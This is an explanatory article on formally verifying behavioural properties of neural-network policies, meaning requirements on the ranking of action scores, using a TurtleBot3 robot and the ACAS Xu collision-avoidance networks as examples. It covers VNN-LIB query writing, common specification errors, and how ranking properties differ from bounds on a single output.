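# Behavioural properties in neural network verification: proving that an agent prefers one action to another

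## What is checked when a neural network's decisions are verified?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a written requirement. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a requirement, and tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input in a stated set or to find an input for which it fails. For an image classifier, the requirement might be that small changes to the pixels never change the label. Behavioural properties are requirements on which action a network chooses, for networks such as the controller of a robot or the collision-avoidance logic of an aircraft. For example, a robot with an obstacle close on its right should never turn right.

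A neural network verifier checks a handful of properties that people can write down and that any acceptable network should have. Conventional software verification often compares a program with the exact function it should compute. As Landers and Doryab (2023) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, this rarely works for neural networks, because people train them to compute functions that nobody can write down.

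### Scores and actions

Many of these networks come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent learns a policy, which maps what it observes to a choice of action. A deep Q-network, one standard design, takes a list of numbers describing the situation and outputs one number for each available action. That number estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Other designs output unnormalised log-probabilities instead. Here, "score" means either kind of output.

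The agent then takes the action with the highest score, which is called argmax selection. Some agents instead draw an action at random according to the scores, so a higher score only makes an action more likely. Under argmax selection, the choice depends on the margin, the difference between the scores of two actions at the same input, and in particular on its sign. The absolute values don't matter, so scores of 3.1, 2.9 and 0.4 lead to the same action as 103.1, 102.9 and 100.4.

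Between input and scores lie the hidden layers. Each one multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and passes every result through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

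A ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero). If the state of every unit is fixed, the network's scores are linear functions of the input, and comparing them over a region is a routine linear programming problem. But a network with $n$ such units has up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

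### A robot and an aircraft

Two systems serve as examples throughout. One is a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021), its policy takes twelve inputs. Eleven are laser distance readings, taken at fixed angles from 90 degrees on one side to 90 degrees on the other, and the twelfth is the direction of the target relative to the robot's heading. All are rescaled to between 0 and 1. The robot moves forward at constant speed, so the policy controls only the steering. Its three actions are to turn left at 90 degrees per second, turn right at the same rate, or go straight.

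ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turning advice. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified avionics. They then explored neural networks as a replacement, and the version that Katz and colleagues verified, an early prototype, consists of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

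- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further quantities determine which network applies: the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine time values. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

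In ACAS Xu, the *lowest* score marks the best advisory, which can confuse readers used to reinforcement learning, where the highest is usually best. Negating all five scores gives ordinary argmax selection, so the difference is only a sign convention, but it reverses the inequalities between scores in the ACAS Xu literature.

### Why testing leaves gaps

The obvious way to check a policy is to run it on many inputs. A small invented network shows what this can miss. Let its only input $x$ be the distance to an obstacle on the right, and let the requirement be that for every $x$ between 0 and 0.07 the score for turning left exceeds the score for turning right. The left score is always 1. Three ReLUs produce the right score:

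$$r(x) = 10000\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.0332) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.0335) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.0338)\bigr].$$

The right score $r$ has a narrow spike between $x = 0.033$ and $x = 0.034$. It reaches 3 at $x = 0.0335$, and the agent turns towards the obstacle whenever $x$ is between 0.0333 and 0.0337. A tester who tries 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.07 would miss the spike, because the score is 0 at all 71 points. The weights are extreme, and training may seldom produce such a sharp spike, but passing the tests does not rule one out.

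With one input, the tester could use a finer grid. With the robot's twelve inputs, trying a hundred values for each gives $10^{24}$ combinations, which would take about 30 million years at a billion evaluations per second. Even then, the tester could prove nothing about the points in between without a bound on how fast the scores can change as the inputs change, and computing such a bound is already a form of verification.

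Another weakness of simulation is that it concentrates on situations the agent usually reaches. Corsi and colleagues recorded the states visited in 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and found that the inputs that violated their safety property were ones the agent rarely encountered. Certification work for the ACAS family had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks with continuous inputs. A grid of 1.5 million points over five inputs has only about 17 values along each. Each encounter passes through many combinations of input values, so the simulations covered more than 1.5 million points, but still a finite number.

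### The verification query

A verifier works on the whole input set at once. The question put to it, a verification query, has a precondition that says which inputs count and a postcondition that says what must be true of the outputs. Landers and Doryab write the requirement as

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y},$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of acceptable outputs. In most of the cases below $\mathcal{X}$ is an input box, meaning that each input variable has a lower and an upper limit and may take any value between them, independently of the others. The verifier searches for an input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

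For the invented network, the search takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of states, but only four can occur because, for example, an input above 0.0335 is also above 0.0332. Below 0.0332 the right score is 0, so there is no solution there. Between 0.0332 and 0.0335 the right score is $10000(x - 0.0332)$, which reaches the left score of 1 at $x = 0.0333$. The verifier can therefore stop and return, for example, $x = 0.0334$, where the scores are 2 for right and 1 for left. If the left score were 4 throughout, none of the four pieces would contain a solution, and the property would hold for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

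One of the ACAS Xu queries describes a head-on encounter. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and flying almost exactly the opposite course. The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so "clear of conflict", which means no turn, must not score lowest. The verifier therefore searches these ranges for an input at which it does. Katz and colleagues ran the query on 42 of the 45 networks, which took nearly eight hours of computation in total, and proved that no such input exists for any of them.

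In another of their queries, the property did not hold. When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. The verifier found an input where it did neither. ACAS Xu has a lookup table that serves as a reference, which most learned policies lack, and the table gave different advice at that input. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the counterexample confirmed it.

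Each of these queries concerns a single evaluation of the network, in which one observation produces one set of scores and one choice. The queries do not cover how the aircraft or robot moves afterwards.

The meaning of $\mathcal{Y}$ varies between papers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it as the set of *unsafe* outputs, so any output in $\mathcal{Y}$ is a violation, but its example of a robot with an obstacle ahead uses $\mathcal{Y}$ for the safe ordering of the scores. It therefore helps to check whether $\mathcal{Y}$ is the safe or the unsafe set before reading any result.

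### What a verdict is worth

A verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists, and the counterexample is easier to check. Anyone can feed it to the network and look at the scores. The proof has no such quick test, and its value depends on how reliable the verifier is.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Some fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a region guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs, but that region may be larger than the true one. If the whole region satisfies the requirement, the property is proved. Otherwise, the answer may be "unknown". The procedure behind Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but it can take too long to finish in practice. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties, which covered almost the entire range of inputs, timed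 out on the single network that Katz and colleagues tried. They also acknowledged that their program used floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors mean that the implementation lacks the procedure's full guarantee of soundness.

Rounding matters most when two scores nearly tie, because a small error can then change whether a requirement on their order holds. The field's annual competition has rules for this. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers recompute the outputs of every submitted counterexample on a fixed reference system. The input must satisfy the precondition exactly. If the outputs break the requirement only when the organisers allow a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's claim to have proved the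 property. A correct verdict earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which suggests that the field considers unsoundness a serious fault.

The names of the verdicts cause confusion because papers use them in opposite ways. Most solvers descend from programs that decide whether a set of constraints is satisfiable, and the constraints they receive describe a counterexample. SAT therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while UNSAT means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. Katz and colleagues and the competition follow this convention, but Corsi and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, use SAT for a property that the network respects and UNSAT for one that it violates. Readers who assume the usual meaning will read every result in that paper backwards, a problem that the terms "proved" and "refuted" avoid.

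### Where the term comes from

Requirements on the order of scores were in use before they were called "behavioral properties". Of the ten ACAS Xu properties from 2017, nine concern which advisory has the lowest or highest score, and only one sets a numerical limit on a score. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced the term in a 2021 paper, using it for requirements that describe an agent's general conduct over a wide range of situations and are meant to ensure that it "always makes rational decisions". They argued that existing tools suited narrow input sets and limits on single outputs, whereas verifying a policy requires comparing several outputs over large sets. They proposed writing such requirements as inequalities between scores and checking them with a verifier called ProVe, which cuts the input box into many small boxes and checks them in parallel on a graphics processor. Because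 a trained network rarely complies everywhere over such large sets, they also proposed measuring the violation rate, the share of the input set on which the property fails. They tested the approach on ACAS, the TurtleBot3 and a robotic arm. The paper grew from a preprint, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020), which already contained the inequality between scores and the violation rate but not the term. The preprint's method was weaker because it estimated the range of each score from sampled inputs and so could not give a proof.

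The term's meaning has since widened. Marzari and colleagues, including Marchesini, call any such requirement on a single decision a "local behavioral property" in their 2026 survey. They also extend the phrase to whole trajectories, such as the requirement that a robot starting anywhere in a given region never collides. ProVe was built to check properties in the narrower sense, a required order among the scores for every input in a given set.

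## What exactly does a behavioural property say?

"Turn left rather than right", "turn left" and "don't turn right" are all requirements on the order of the action scores, but they differ when the agent has a third action. Let $f_i(x)$ be the score of action $i$ at input $x$, and let $\mathcal{X}$ be the input set.

A *preference* for action $j$ over action $i$ requires $j$ to outscore $i$ at every input:

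$$f_j(x) > f_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

A *command* to choose $j$ requires $j$ to outscore all the other actions, so it joins several preferences with "and":

$$f_j(x) > f_i(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and every } i \neq j.$$

A *prohibition* on action $k$ requires only that, at each input, at least one other action has a higher score. It joins its comparisons with "or", and the action that beats $k$ may differ from one input to the next:

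$$\max_{i \neq k} f_i(x) > f_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Suppose a robot gives going straight a score of 5, turning left 2 and turning right 1. It prefers turning left to turning right, but it goes straight. If we swap the scores of the two turns, it still doesn't turn right, although it no longer prefers turning left to turning right. So a command to choose $j$ implies a preference for $j$ over any other action $i$, and that preference implies a prohibition on $i$, but neither converse holds when there are three or more actions. With two actions, all three requirements are equivalent.

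Prohibitions can also combine to require a particular action. If every action except $j$ is outscored by another action, $j$ must be the top action. This matters when people write rules separately. Corsi and colleagues required their TurtleBot3 never to turn left with an obstacle close on the left, and never to turn right with one close on the right. When obstacles are close on both sides, the two rules together require the robot to go straight. A robot that could only turn left or right could not satisfy both rules in that situation.

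All of this assumes argmax selection. If the agent samples its actions, a prohibition guarantees only that $k$ is never the most likely action.

### A prohibition without a single winner

The "or" in a prohibition is easy to mishandle. Suppose an agent has one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and three actions. The two permitted actions score $x$ and $1-x$, and the forbidden one always scores 0.4. The larger of $x$ and $1-x$ is never below 0.5, so the agent never picks the forbidden action. The smallest lead over the forbidden action is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$.

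But neither permitted action beats the forbidden one on every input. The score $x$ fails to exceed 0.4 when $x$ is 0.4 or less, and $1-x$ fails when $x$ is 0.6 or more. If a program checks each permitted action separately over the whole range, both checks fail. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent breaks the rule, because the program has checked whether a single permitted action wins for every input, while the rule requires only that every input has some permitted action that wins.

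Splitting the range at 0.5 lets two preferences, one for each half, prove the prohibition for the whole range. From 0 to 0.5, the score $1-x$ is at least 0.5, so the action with that score beats the prohibited one throughout that half. From 0.5 to 1, the same is true of the action with score $x$.

Something similar works for any ReLU network on a closed input box. The scores are continuous, so an action that beats $k$ at one input also beats it at all inputs close enough to it. The Lebesgue number lemma, a standard result in topology, then guarantees that whenever a prohibition holds, the box can be split into finitely many pieces, each with a single action that beats $k$ throughout. The lemma doesn't limit the number of pieces, and cutting each of twelve inputs into ten parts gives a trillion.

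### From a rule to a query

Corsi and colleagues illustrate their definition with a simplified robot. Its four inputs are the distances to obstacles in four directions, scaled so that 1 means a metre or more. It has two actions, turning right (score $y_0$) and turning left (score $y_1$). They suppose that the robot, moving at top speed, can still avoid an obstacle 0.07 metres away by turning in the opposite direction. In words, the rule is that if an obstacle is close on the right and the other directions are free, the robot always turns left. With $x_0$ as the distance on the right, the formula is

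$$0 \le x_0 \le 0.07 \ \text{ and } \ 0.07 < x_1, x_2, x_3 \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; y_0 < y_1.$$

"Free" here means only "farther than 7 centimetres", so the rule still requires the robot to turn left when something is 8 centimetres away on the left.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so the query keeps the condition and negates the conclusion. The negation of $y_0 < y_1$ is $y_0 \ge y_1$, which includes ties. The verifier therefore looks for four distances within the stated limits at which turning right scores at least as high as turning left.

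Many verifiers read such queries in VNN-LIB, a text format that the field's annual competition uses. The network itself sits in a separate file. In the notation of version 1.0, where X0, X1 and so on are the inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on are the scores, the constraints are:

```
(assert (and (>= X0 0.0)  (<= X0 0.07)))
(assert (and (>  X1 0.07) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (and (>  X2 0.07) (<= X2 1.0)))
(assert (and (>  X3 0.07) (<= X3 1.0)))
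(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true at once. The last line therefore describes the robot misbehaving, and the robot's designers want the answer to be "unsatisfiable".

With more actions, negation turns every "and" in the requirement into an "or", and every "or" into an "and". A query that checks a command to choose action 0 out of three needs an "or":

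```
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

A query that checks a prohibition on action 0 needs only two plain assertions:

```
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
(assert (>= Y0 Y2))
```

The prohibition is more awkward to state than the command, but the search for its counterexamples is simpler. They satisfy a single list of inequalities, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for problems stated as a list of linear constraints on inputs and outputs. A command over five actions can be checked with four such lists, one for each rival action that might win.

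Daggitt (2025) announced the current version of the format, 2.0, on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. It keeps the comparisons and connectives of version 1.0, so ranking constraints need little change beyond how their variables are declared and numbered. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 defines the grammar and the meaning. It also lets one query refer to several networks or several uses of the same network, which a rule relating two inputs would need.

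VNN-LIB's grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not", so users or their tools must negate the property themselves when they write a query. In DNNV, a verification toolkit with its own specification language, users instead write the property itself, with "for all" and "implies". For example, they can state that the top-scoring class stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one.

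### Prohibitions written as something else

Because the simplified robot has only two actions, its rule is a preference, a command and a prohibition at the same time. With more actions these differ, which reveals a gap in the 2021 paper. Corsi and colleagues define a behavioural property as the single inequality $y_j > y_i$, which is a preference. They explain that such a property ensures that an action is "always preferred over the others", which describes a command. But most of the rules they test are prohibitions, on agents with three or more actions. "If there is an obstacle close to the left never turn left" applies to a robot that can also go straight. The matching ACAS rule forbids two of five advisories, because both the weak and the strong left turn count as turning left. For a robotic arm with twelve outputs, they correctly state that the score for rotating a joint past its limit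 must be lower than at least one of the others.

The printed inequality would give wrong verdicts for these rules. Suppose "never turn left" is written as "right outscores left". A robot that scores straight at 5, left at 2 and right at 1 would then count as breaking the rule, even though it drives straight. For a command, a single inequality is instead too lax, because a third action can still have the highest score.

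*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) contains a different slip. It writes the requirement never to select action $k$ as $y_k < y_i$ for *every* other action $i$, which would force $k$ to have the lowest score. If the forbidden action scores 2 and the others 1 and 3, the formula is false even though the agent picks the action that scores 3. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the forbidden action's score from all the scores and counts a violation only if the largest difference is 0 or less. In the paper's worked example, the forbidden action scores 3 and the others 1 and 2, so the differences are 0, −2 and −1, and the input counts as a violation. In the earlier example, the differences would be 0, −1 and 1, so the input would not count as a violation.

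Rules about directions often forbid several actions at once. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained a small autonomous boat with seven steering actions, three to each side and one straight ahead. They write "go straight or turn right" as a comparison between two lists, with the three left-turn scores below the four others. If this means that every left-turn score must lie below every other score, it is too strict, because the boat could go straight ahead and still break the rule by scoring a strong right turn below a weak left one. The rule only needs the best permitted action to beat the best forbidden one:

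$$\max_{i \text{ permitted}} f_i(x) > \max_{k \text{ forbidden}} f_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

This is equivalent to a separate prohibition on each forbidden action. The lists also include details that the sentences leave out. With obstacles on both sides, the boat's rule is "go straight", but the formula's permitted actions include weak left and weak right turns.

### Ties, signs and other traps

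All the inequalities above are strict, so a tie counts as a failure. This is safer because the action chosen at a tie depends on how the program breaks it, and many programs take whichever tied action comes first in the list. Suppose a network gives every action a score of 0 over some region. A prohibition written with $\ge$ instead of $>$ would hold throughout the region, yet the agent would always take the forbidden action there if that action were listed first. The query negates the property, so a strict requirement becomes a non-strict assertion, such as `(>= Y0 Y1)`. Writing `>` there would let ties pass as compliant.

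Near-ties are a problem too, because rounding can reverse them. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query declares the type of numbers the network uses. Declaring them as "real" allows the verifier to use exact real arithmetic even though the deployed network rounds, and Roy and colleagues accept that the result may then be unsound. A cautious query writer can guard against this by requiring a minimum lead larger than the possible rounding error. For example, changing the last line of the robot query to `(>= (+ Y0 0.001) Y1)` requires turning left to beat turning right by more than 0.001.

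Comparisons between scores are reversed when the agent chooses the action with the lowest score, as in ACAS Xu, instead of the highest. For ACAS Xu, the assertion `(<= Y0 Y1)` means that action 0 is at least as good as action 1, whereas for a deep Q-network it means that action 0 is no better than action 1. A VNN-LIB file has no place to record how the agent uses the scores to choose an action, so whoever writes the property has to know whether a lower or higher score is better.

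People can agree on the scores and still confuse the safe outputs with the unsafe ones, as in the survey by Marzari and colleagues. Their definition treats $\mathcal{Y}$ as the unsafe set, but in their example of a robot with an obstacle ahead, they set $\mathcal{Y}$ to $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, where $y_0$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ score driving forward, left and right. This inequality correctly expresses a ban on driving forward, so it describes the safe outputs. Taken together, the definition and the example would flag a robot that turns away from the obstacle and clear one that always drives into it. The survey's other definition, for verifiers that compute a region containing all the outputs, confuses "every" with "some". Under this definition, a violation is reported only when every output in the region is unsafe, so a policy that misbehaves on half its inputs would not count as a violation.

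Mistakes in numbering the actions cause similar problems. In the boat paper, Marchesini and colleagues first assign outputs 0 to 2 to left turns and 4 to 6 to right turns, but their section on verification reverses the order. The formulas match the second numbering, so anyone who applied them to a network built with the first would forbid the boat to steer away from an obstacle and allow it to steer towards one.

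The input limits can also be wrong. The ACAS Xu networks expect rescaled inputs, according to the DNNV documentation, so limits left in feet and radians would select the wrong region. If an author swaps a lower and an upper limit, no input satisfies both, and the verifier correctly reports that it found no counterexample. The rule then looks proved although no inputs were checked. A simple precaution against most of these errors is to choose a situation the rule covers, make up scores that would produce the wrong action, and confirm by hand that the situation and scores satisfy every assertion in the query.

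### The ten ACAS Xu properties

The list Katz and colleagues published in 2017 shows which kinds of ranking requirement were already in use. In the table, the best advisory has the lowest score, and "clear" is short for "clear of conflict".

| No. | Situation | Requirement | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" scores at most 1,500 | Bound | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
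| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" does not score highest | Ranking (never the worst) | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | "Clear" does not score lowest | Prohibition | Proved on 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | "Clear" does not score lowest | Prohibition | Proved on 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" scores lowest | Command | Proved on 1 |
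| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" scores lowest | Command | Proved on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn scores lowest | Prohibition on two actions | Timed out on 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear" scores lowest | Prohibition on the other three | Refuted on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" scores lowest | Command | Proved on 1 |
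| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" scores lowest | Command | Proved on 1 |

Property 2 is unusual in requiring only that the network never rank "clear" as the worst advisory, so the network can still choose any advisory. A reader who assumes that the highest score wins would misread the property as forbidding the network to leave the aircraft alone when the intruder is slow and more than ten miles away, which would make no sense. The networks violated the property in 35 of 36 cases, and Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, a network may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away.

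The input set need not be a single box. Property 6 excludes intruders roughly ahead, which leaves one range of angles to the left and another to the right. A verifier that accepts only boxes has to check the two ranges separately.

Four of the ten properties are commands and four are prohibitions. The 2017 paper also contains another family of commands, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it chooses the same action throughout a small box around that input, so the command is to choose whatever action it chooses at the centre. Katz and colleagues tested this at five inputs with five box sizes. At one input, Reluplex found a change of advisory when each coordinate could move by 0.05, and proved that there was none when each could move by only 0.025.

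The list is still used as a benchmark. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for its R2026a software release, covers all the ACAS Xu properties in the VNN-COMP set.

Comparing outputs was therefore hardly new in 2021. Corsi and colleagues conceded that users could adapt limits on a single output to simple decisions, but said that this meant modifying the network by hand and added overhead. That objection is fair for verifiers that compute the range of each output separately, but not for Reluplex, which accepts inequalities between outputs directly. Property 7 had also already used a large input set. The 2017 list doesn't include a preference between two named actions, which is the only form that the 2021 paper prints as its definition, but this form is the simplest of the three and a building block of every command. The 2021 paper's broad rules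 of conduct and its violation rate are more original.

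## How does it differ from a bound on an output, and when is each the right requirement?

In their 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues print two formulas, one for the kind of property that earlier verifiers usually checked and one for their own. Both start from the condition that the input lies in a given box, and they differ in what must then be true of the outputs:

$$\text{bound:}\quad f_j(x) \in [c, d] \qquad\qquad \text{preference:}\quad f_j(x) > f_i(x).$$

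A bound property compares one output with fixed numbers, while a preference compares two outputs with each other. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot's scores for turning left and turning right both stay between 0 and 10. The scores could be 7 and 3 or 3 and 7, so the proof doesn't settle which way the robot turns. Bounds on two scores imply a preference only when the intervals don't overlap. For example, if the score for turning left stays between 5 and 10 and the score for turning right stays between 0 and 4, the score for turning left is always higher. A preference doesn't imply any bound, because scores of 1,000,001 and 1,000,000 satisfy it as well as 2 and 1 do.

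### Adding the same number to every score

Adding the same number to every action's score doesn't change how the scores compare, so every preference, command and prohibition that held before still holds. The number can differ between inputs, as long as all the actions at a given input get the same one. However, adding a number to every score can violate a bound. Scores of 8, 6 and 1 lie between 0 and 10, but subtracting 50 from each puts all three outside that range, even though the agent still takes the same action.

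Shifts like this can come from ordinary training choices. Engineers often speed up learning with reward shaping, which adds bonuses to the reward. In one common form, each state $s$ has a potential $\Phi(s)$, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. When the discounted bonuses along a path are summed, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only $-\Phi(s)$ from the starting state, which doesn't depend on the action. As *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) recounts, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy, and the optimal value of every action in state $s$ falls by exactly $\Phi(s)$. Two teams could therefore train the same robot with different potentials and get networks that make the same choices, only one of which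 meets a bound on the scores. Trained networks only approximate the optimal values, so in practice the match would be rough.

Learning errors also change the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared the values that deep Q-networks predicted in six Atari games with the returns the trained agents collected. The predictions were consistently too high, and vastly so in some games. One cause is that training repeatedly takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose five actions are all truly worth 10, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of 4. The paper's first theorem then implies that the highest estimate is at least 11, so an upper bound of 10 would fail even though the estimates are right on average.

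Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all the values were too high by the same amount, the agent's preferences would not change. But they expect real errors to differ between states and actions, which can reverse the order of the actions' values. A uniform shift therefore doesn't affect whether a ranking property holds, but other learning errors can. That is useful, because a verifier should find errors that change the agent's choice.

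### A preference as a bound on the margin

Bounds and preferences nevertheless belong to the same mathematical family. Both are linear constraints on the vector of outputs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$:

$$a_1 y_1 + a_2 y_2 + \dots + a_n y_n > b.$$

For a lower limit on $y_j$, the coefficient $a_j$ is 1, the others are 0, and $b$ is the limit. For a preference for $j$ over $i$, $a_j$ is 1, $a_i$ is −1, and $b$ is 0. Adding $g$ to every output increases the left side by $g$ times the sum of the coefficients. That sum is 0 for a preference and 1 for a lower limit, so the shift affects only the limit.

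*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to turn any such constraint into a bound on a single new output. The method adds a final layer that computes the left side minus $b$, then looks for the smallest value of this output over the input set. If the minimum is positive, the property holds by at least that amount. If it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. For a preference, the new output is the margin $f_j(x) - f_i(x)$, which must stay above 0.

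Suppose the last hidden layer has two ReLUs with outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the scores are

$$f_{\text{left}} = 2h_1 + h_2 + 1, \qquad f_{\text{right}} = h_1 - h_2.$$

The margin is $h_1 + 2h_2 + 1$. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the margin is at least 1 and the network prefers left over right at every input. In real networks, the coefficients in the margin are rarely all nonnegative, so the verifier has to analyse the earlier layers to find the smallest possible margin.

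Commands and prohibitions also reduce to one output. A command holds if the smallest of its margins is positive, and a prohibition holds if the largest margin over the forbidden action is positive. A network can compute a maximum with a ReLU, since $\max(u, v) = v + \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v)$, and a minimum in a similar way. The conversion lets a single procedure handle properties with several "or" clauses, which Katz and colleagues had split into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues note that it doesn't make the problem easier. Ordinary bounds can be converted in the same way. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a later version of this work, has a toy example in which an output must stay above −5, so the new output is the old one plus 5.

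Corsi and colleagues objected to this manual change to the network and its added overhead, but the change is small. It subtracts one row of the last layer's weights from another. With 50 units in the last hidden layer, that takes 50 subtractions, plus one for the constants. A short script can do it, and the resulting network has fewer outputs.

Many solvers don't need even that. Reluplex and the verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) both accept linear output properties joined by "and" or "or". *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) gave ordering constraints to three quite different engines: the verifiers Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, and the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi.

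The general definition of a safety property, which Corsi and colleagues also give, requires only that the output vector lie in some set $\mathcal{Y}$, and the vectors with $y_j > y_i$ form such a set. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless repeats the objection that the usual definition doesn't allow safety properties to be verified for policies whose outputs represent several actions. This is true of the formula that places one output in an interval.

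### When the number itself matters

A bound is the right requirement when an output's numerical value has a meaning or an effect of its own. Corsi and colleagues give the speed limit of a motor and the probability in a classification task as examples. The TurtleBot3's network scores three actions, but a different design could output the turning rate directly in degrees per second, with positive numbers for left. "Never turn right" would then be the bound "the output is at least 0". Adding 10 to this output would make the robot turn left 10 degrees per second faster, so such a shift would no longer be harmless.

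A third design could output the speeds of the left and right wheels. The robot turns right when its left wheel is faster, so the rule becomes a comparison between two outputs even though both are physical quantities. But the comparison doesn't limit how fast the robot drives. If both wheels speed up by one metre per second, the left wheel is still faster, but the robot may crash. This design needs a comparison for the direction and bounds for the speed.

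Conversely, a rule that sounds like a bound can turn out to be a ranking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical arm that must stay inside a safe workspace. The limits of the workspace are bounds on the arm's position, but the position is an input to the network. Along each axis, the agent can move half a millimetre forward or back, or stay still. The rule therefore forbids the outward move at the edge of the workspace, and a verifier can check it by comparing the scores of the available moves.

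Scores can also be meaningful in themselves. If an agent's only reward is −1 for a collision, which ends the episode, and later rewards are not discounted, an action's score estimates the negative of the probability of a collision. Requiring the chosen action's score to stay above −0.01 therefore requires the network to predict a risk below 1%. This restricts only the prediction, which can be far from what happens, as the overestimates in the Atari games show. Such a bound also doesn't determine which action the network chooses. An ACAS Xu network, which advises the action with the lowest score, could meet the limit of 1,500 on "clear of conflict" and still advise a turn by giving the turn a score of 1,000.

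### Agents that sample their actions

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several reasons for letting an agent sample its actions, including exploration, observations that show only part of the situation, and the need to balance several objectives. The usual rule is the softmax, which gives action $j$ the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

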